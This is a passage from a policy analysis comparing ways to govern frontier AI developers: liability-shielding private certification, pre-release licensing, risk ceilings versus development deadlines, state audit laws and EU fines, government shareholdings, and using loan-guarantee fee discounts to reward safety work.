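*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes nearly the opposite bargain. Developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies that a government commission licenses. Each body would publish safety and security standards and audit its developers once a year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model couldn't sue the developer.

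A developer would lose the protection by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and would remain liable if its own model escaped from a test and caused damage. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a certifier that it found had ignored violations. Every developer that relied on that certifier would then lose protection, which would give developers some reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

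Ball argues that courts are a poor place to set safety standards for AI. Judges and juries have no special expertise, and only about half of the money awarded in injury cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85 percent under the federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. He compares AI developers to phone companies, which fraud victims can't sue over a criminal's call. But a developer, unlike a phone company, can train its product to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon. The comparison therefore supports partial protection from lawsuits better than complete protection.

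The offer's value depends on how much developers fear being sued. A developer that expects to pay $60 million a year over customer misuse will accept standards that cost up to that much, while one that expects to pay $5 million will accept only very cheap ones. Once certified, a developer has less reason to exceed the standard. Friedman's scheme would make accidents more expensive for developers and let them decide how to prevent accidents. Ball's would reward developers for following particular practices, partly at the expense of victims, who would lose a source of compensation.

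Combining the two schemes as they stand wouldn't work for misuse disasters, because a certified developer would owe no damages for its rivals to share. But Ball allows for a version that protects certified developers only when property damage is below a threshold such as $500 million. Certification could then govern smaller cases while shared liability covered catastrophes, which seems better than either scheme alone.

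### Approval before release

With binding rules, the government doesn't need to make safety profitable. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a system in which a developer needs permission to train, and again to release, any model that exceeds a computing threshold. Before training, the developer would describe the model, predict its abilities and show that its own security was adequate. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after the regulator had checked the results, and would have to follow safety conditions afterwards.

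The approval rule creates a far larger incentive than the fee discount. If a new model would earn $500 million a month, a developer loses more from one month without approval than it would save from six years of the $80 million annual discount. The rule also applies to developers that have never borrowed.

The model for this system is the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. *Certified Safe* credits it with a record of only two deaths on US commercial flights between 2010 and 2024. But the agency let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 Max, and two of the planes crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator that relied on developers' staff for expertise could make the same mistake.

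*Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for a safe model, or reliable tests for them. A computing threshold may also cover harmless models. A developer denied permission to sell a model could still use it internally.

ARI's August 2026 proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover such internal use. It would apply to developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards, inspect the developers and test their models. In an emergency, senior officials could halt work for 72 hours but would have to ask a court to extend the halt. ARI says the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. If so, clear rules would help developers as well as the public, because companies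 would know what to prepare for.

### Promising a limit on danger and a limit on delay

A regulator could set a risk ceiling, which limits the chance of catastrophe in any month. It could also set a deadline for new abilities, so that a foreign rival doesn't take the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that it may be impossible to meet both.

Gan uses the same illustrative 18-month scenario as in his work on computing power. The ceiling is a hazard of about 5 percent a month for three companies together, and the deadline allows 12 months of delay. Without any safety research, the final model's danger would be about 57 times the ceiling. The shortest time in which research could reduce it enough is

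T = ln(h / c) / (a × m)

Here h is the final model's monthly danger without safety research, c is the ceiling, and m is how much safety knowledge a company can gain in a month if it uses every chip for safety. If the scenario's assumption is right, the productivity of that research, a, equals 1 and T is about 17 months, within the 30 that the deadline allows. If a is below 0.57, T exceeds 30 months and no rule makes it possible to keep both promises.

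The calculation sets aside no computing power for building the models, so a real plan needs more productive research than it suggests. In Gan's plan, the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety and then develops its models at the original pace. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only 12.5 percent of its chips instead of 50, and the developer can keep using the rest for safety. The plan meets both promises if a is at least 0.69. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

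Customers would get no service for 30 months and would lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that a was at least 1, the rule would need to require only 7.5 months of safety work at the start, and customers would lose 4.1 percent. Better evidence about how well safety research works would therefore greatly reduce customers' losses under strict rules.

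The regulator could instead fix the shares of computing power that go to safety and to customers. That would make the delay predictable but leave the danger uncertain. If safety research proved useless, the shares in Gan's example would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower development means more months operating dangerous models. Under a ceiling, the delay would vary instead, reaching 25 months if research were half as productive as assumed and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

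A ceiling on monthly danger is the more direct protection, but nobody knows how to measure that danger. An inspector has a better chance of checking the share of computing power spent on safety research, although that research is hard to tell apart from other research. Gan also assumes that developers obey the rules.

A fee discount can't guarantee either limit, because a developer can always pay the full fee and continue. A developer that lost all its customers for 30 months would also struggle to repay any loan.

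### Audits and fines now in law

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to also require independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audit rule in Senate Bill 315 covers frontier developers with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. They need an audit every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

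The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. But Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, describes the audit as a check on whether a developer complies with the law's framework requirements. ARI distinguishes this check from a judgement that the framework is good enough, which it wants the government to make. A developer that promises little in its framework could pass the audit even if the government would judge the framework inadequate.

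The fines are small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York. Only the Illinois attorney general can bring a case. A $3 million fine is less than 4 percent of the yearly fee discount in the loan example, though a developer could also lose customers because of a public case.

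The EU AI Act has much larger fines. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not require a yearly independent audit, but it lets the European Commission evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $40 billion of revenue, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion, equal to 15 years of the fee discount.

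More audit duties may follow in the United States. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license auditors for frontier developers, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Complying with federal rules could replace some of the Illinois duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, state officials must list any federal requirements that are at least as strict.

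### Government shareholdings

Unlike a guarantor, a shareholder can vote on who runs a company and gains when its value rises. A 5 percent stake in a developer valued at $965 billion, as Anthropic was, would be worth about $48 billion but would give the government little control. With half the shares, the government could probably choose the directors and have them spend more on safety.

But political pressure could push the other way. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, June 2026) described a White House discussion of using returns from such shares to pay a dividend to American households. Voters would then have a financial reason to oppose a delay. Under the plan officials discussed with Sam Altman, OpenAI would donate the shares. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50 percent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These ideas still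 seem to be under discussion, and no frontier developer appears to have given the government shares.

### Where credit could support a rule

Credit could encourage safety spending before a rule requires it. Suppose it would cost a developer $30 million to get an Illinois-style audit in 2027 and fix the problems it found. Cutting the fee on the $8 billion guarantee by half a percentage point for that year would save the developer $40 million, enough to make an early audit worthwhile. The discount should end on January 1, 2028, because after that the government would be paying $40 million a year for something the law already required. The end date should stay fixed even if the state postpones the audit requirement, or developers would have a reason to lobby for delay.

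The discount could continue for work beyond the legal minimum, such as an audit that judges whether the framework itself is good enough. It could also apply to audits at developers with less than $500 million in revenue, which the Illinois audit rule doesn't cover.

Loans can also help developers meet a requirement they can't afford all at once. If a new rule required a $1 billion secure data centre, a loan guarantee at the full fee could help a smaller developer build it instead of leaving the market. The developer shouldn't also get a safety discount, because the law would require the spending anyway. If a regulator ordered a long pause under a risk ceiling, a loan could cover wages and security while revenue was low.

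A loan contract can make a weak law more expensive to break. A developer that violated the Illinois law might pay a $3 million fine, but could also lose an $80 million discount for the year. This works only while the developer has the loan, and only if the contract specifies which violations would lose it the discount.

The agency would need to revise its list of rewarded work whenever a legislature added a new duty. A seven-year contract signed in 2027 might reward outside testing that Congress made compulsory in 2029. Unless the contract allowed the agency to remove that testing from the list, the government would pay the developer for another five years to run tests the law already required.
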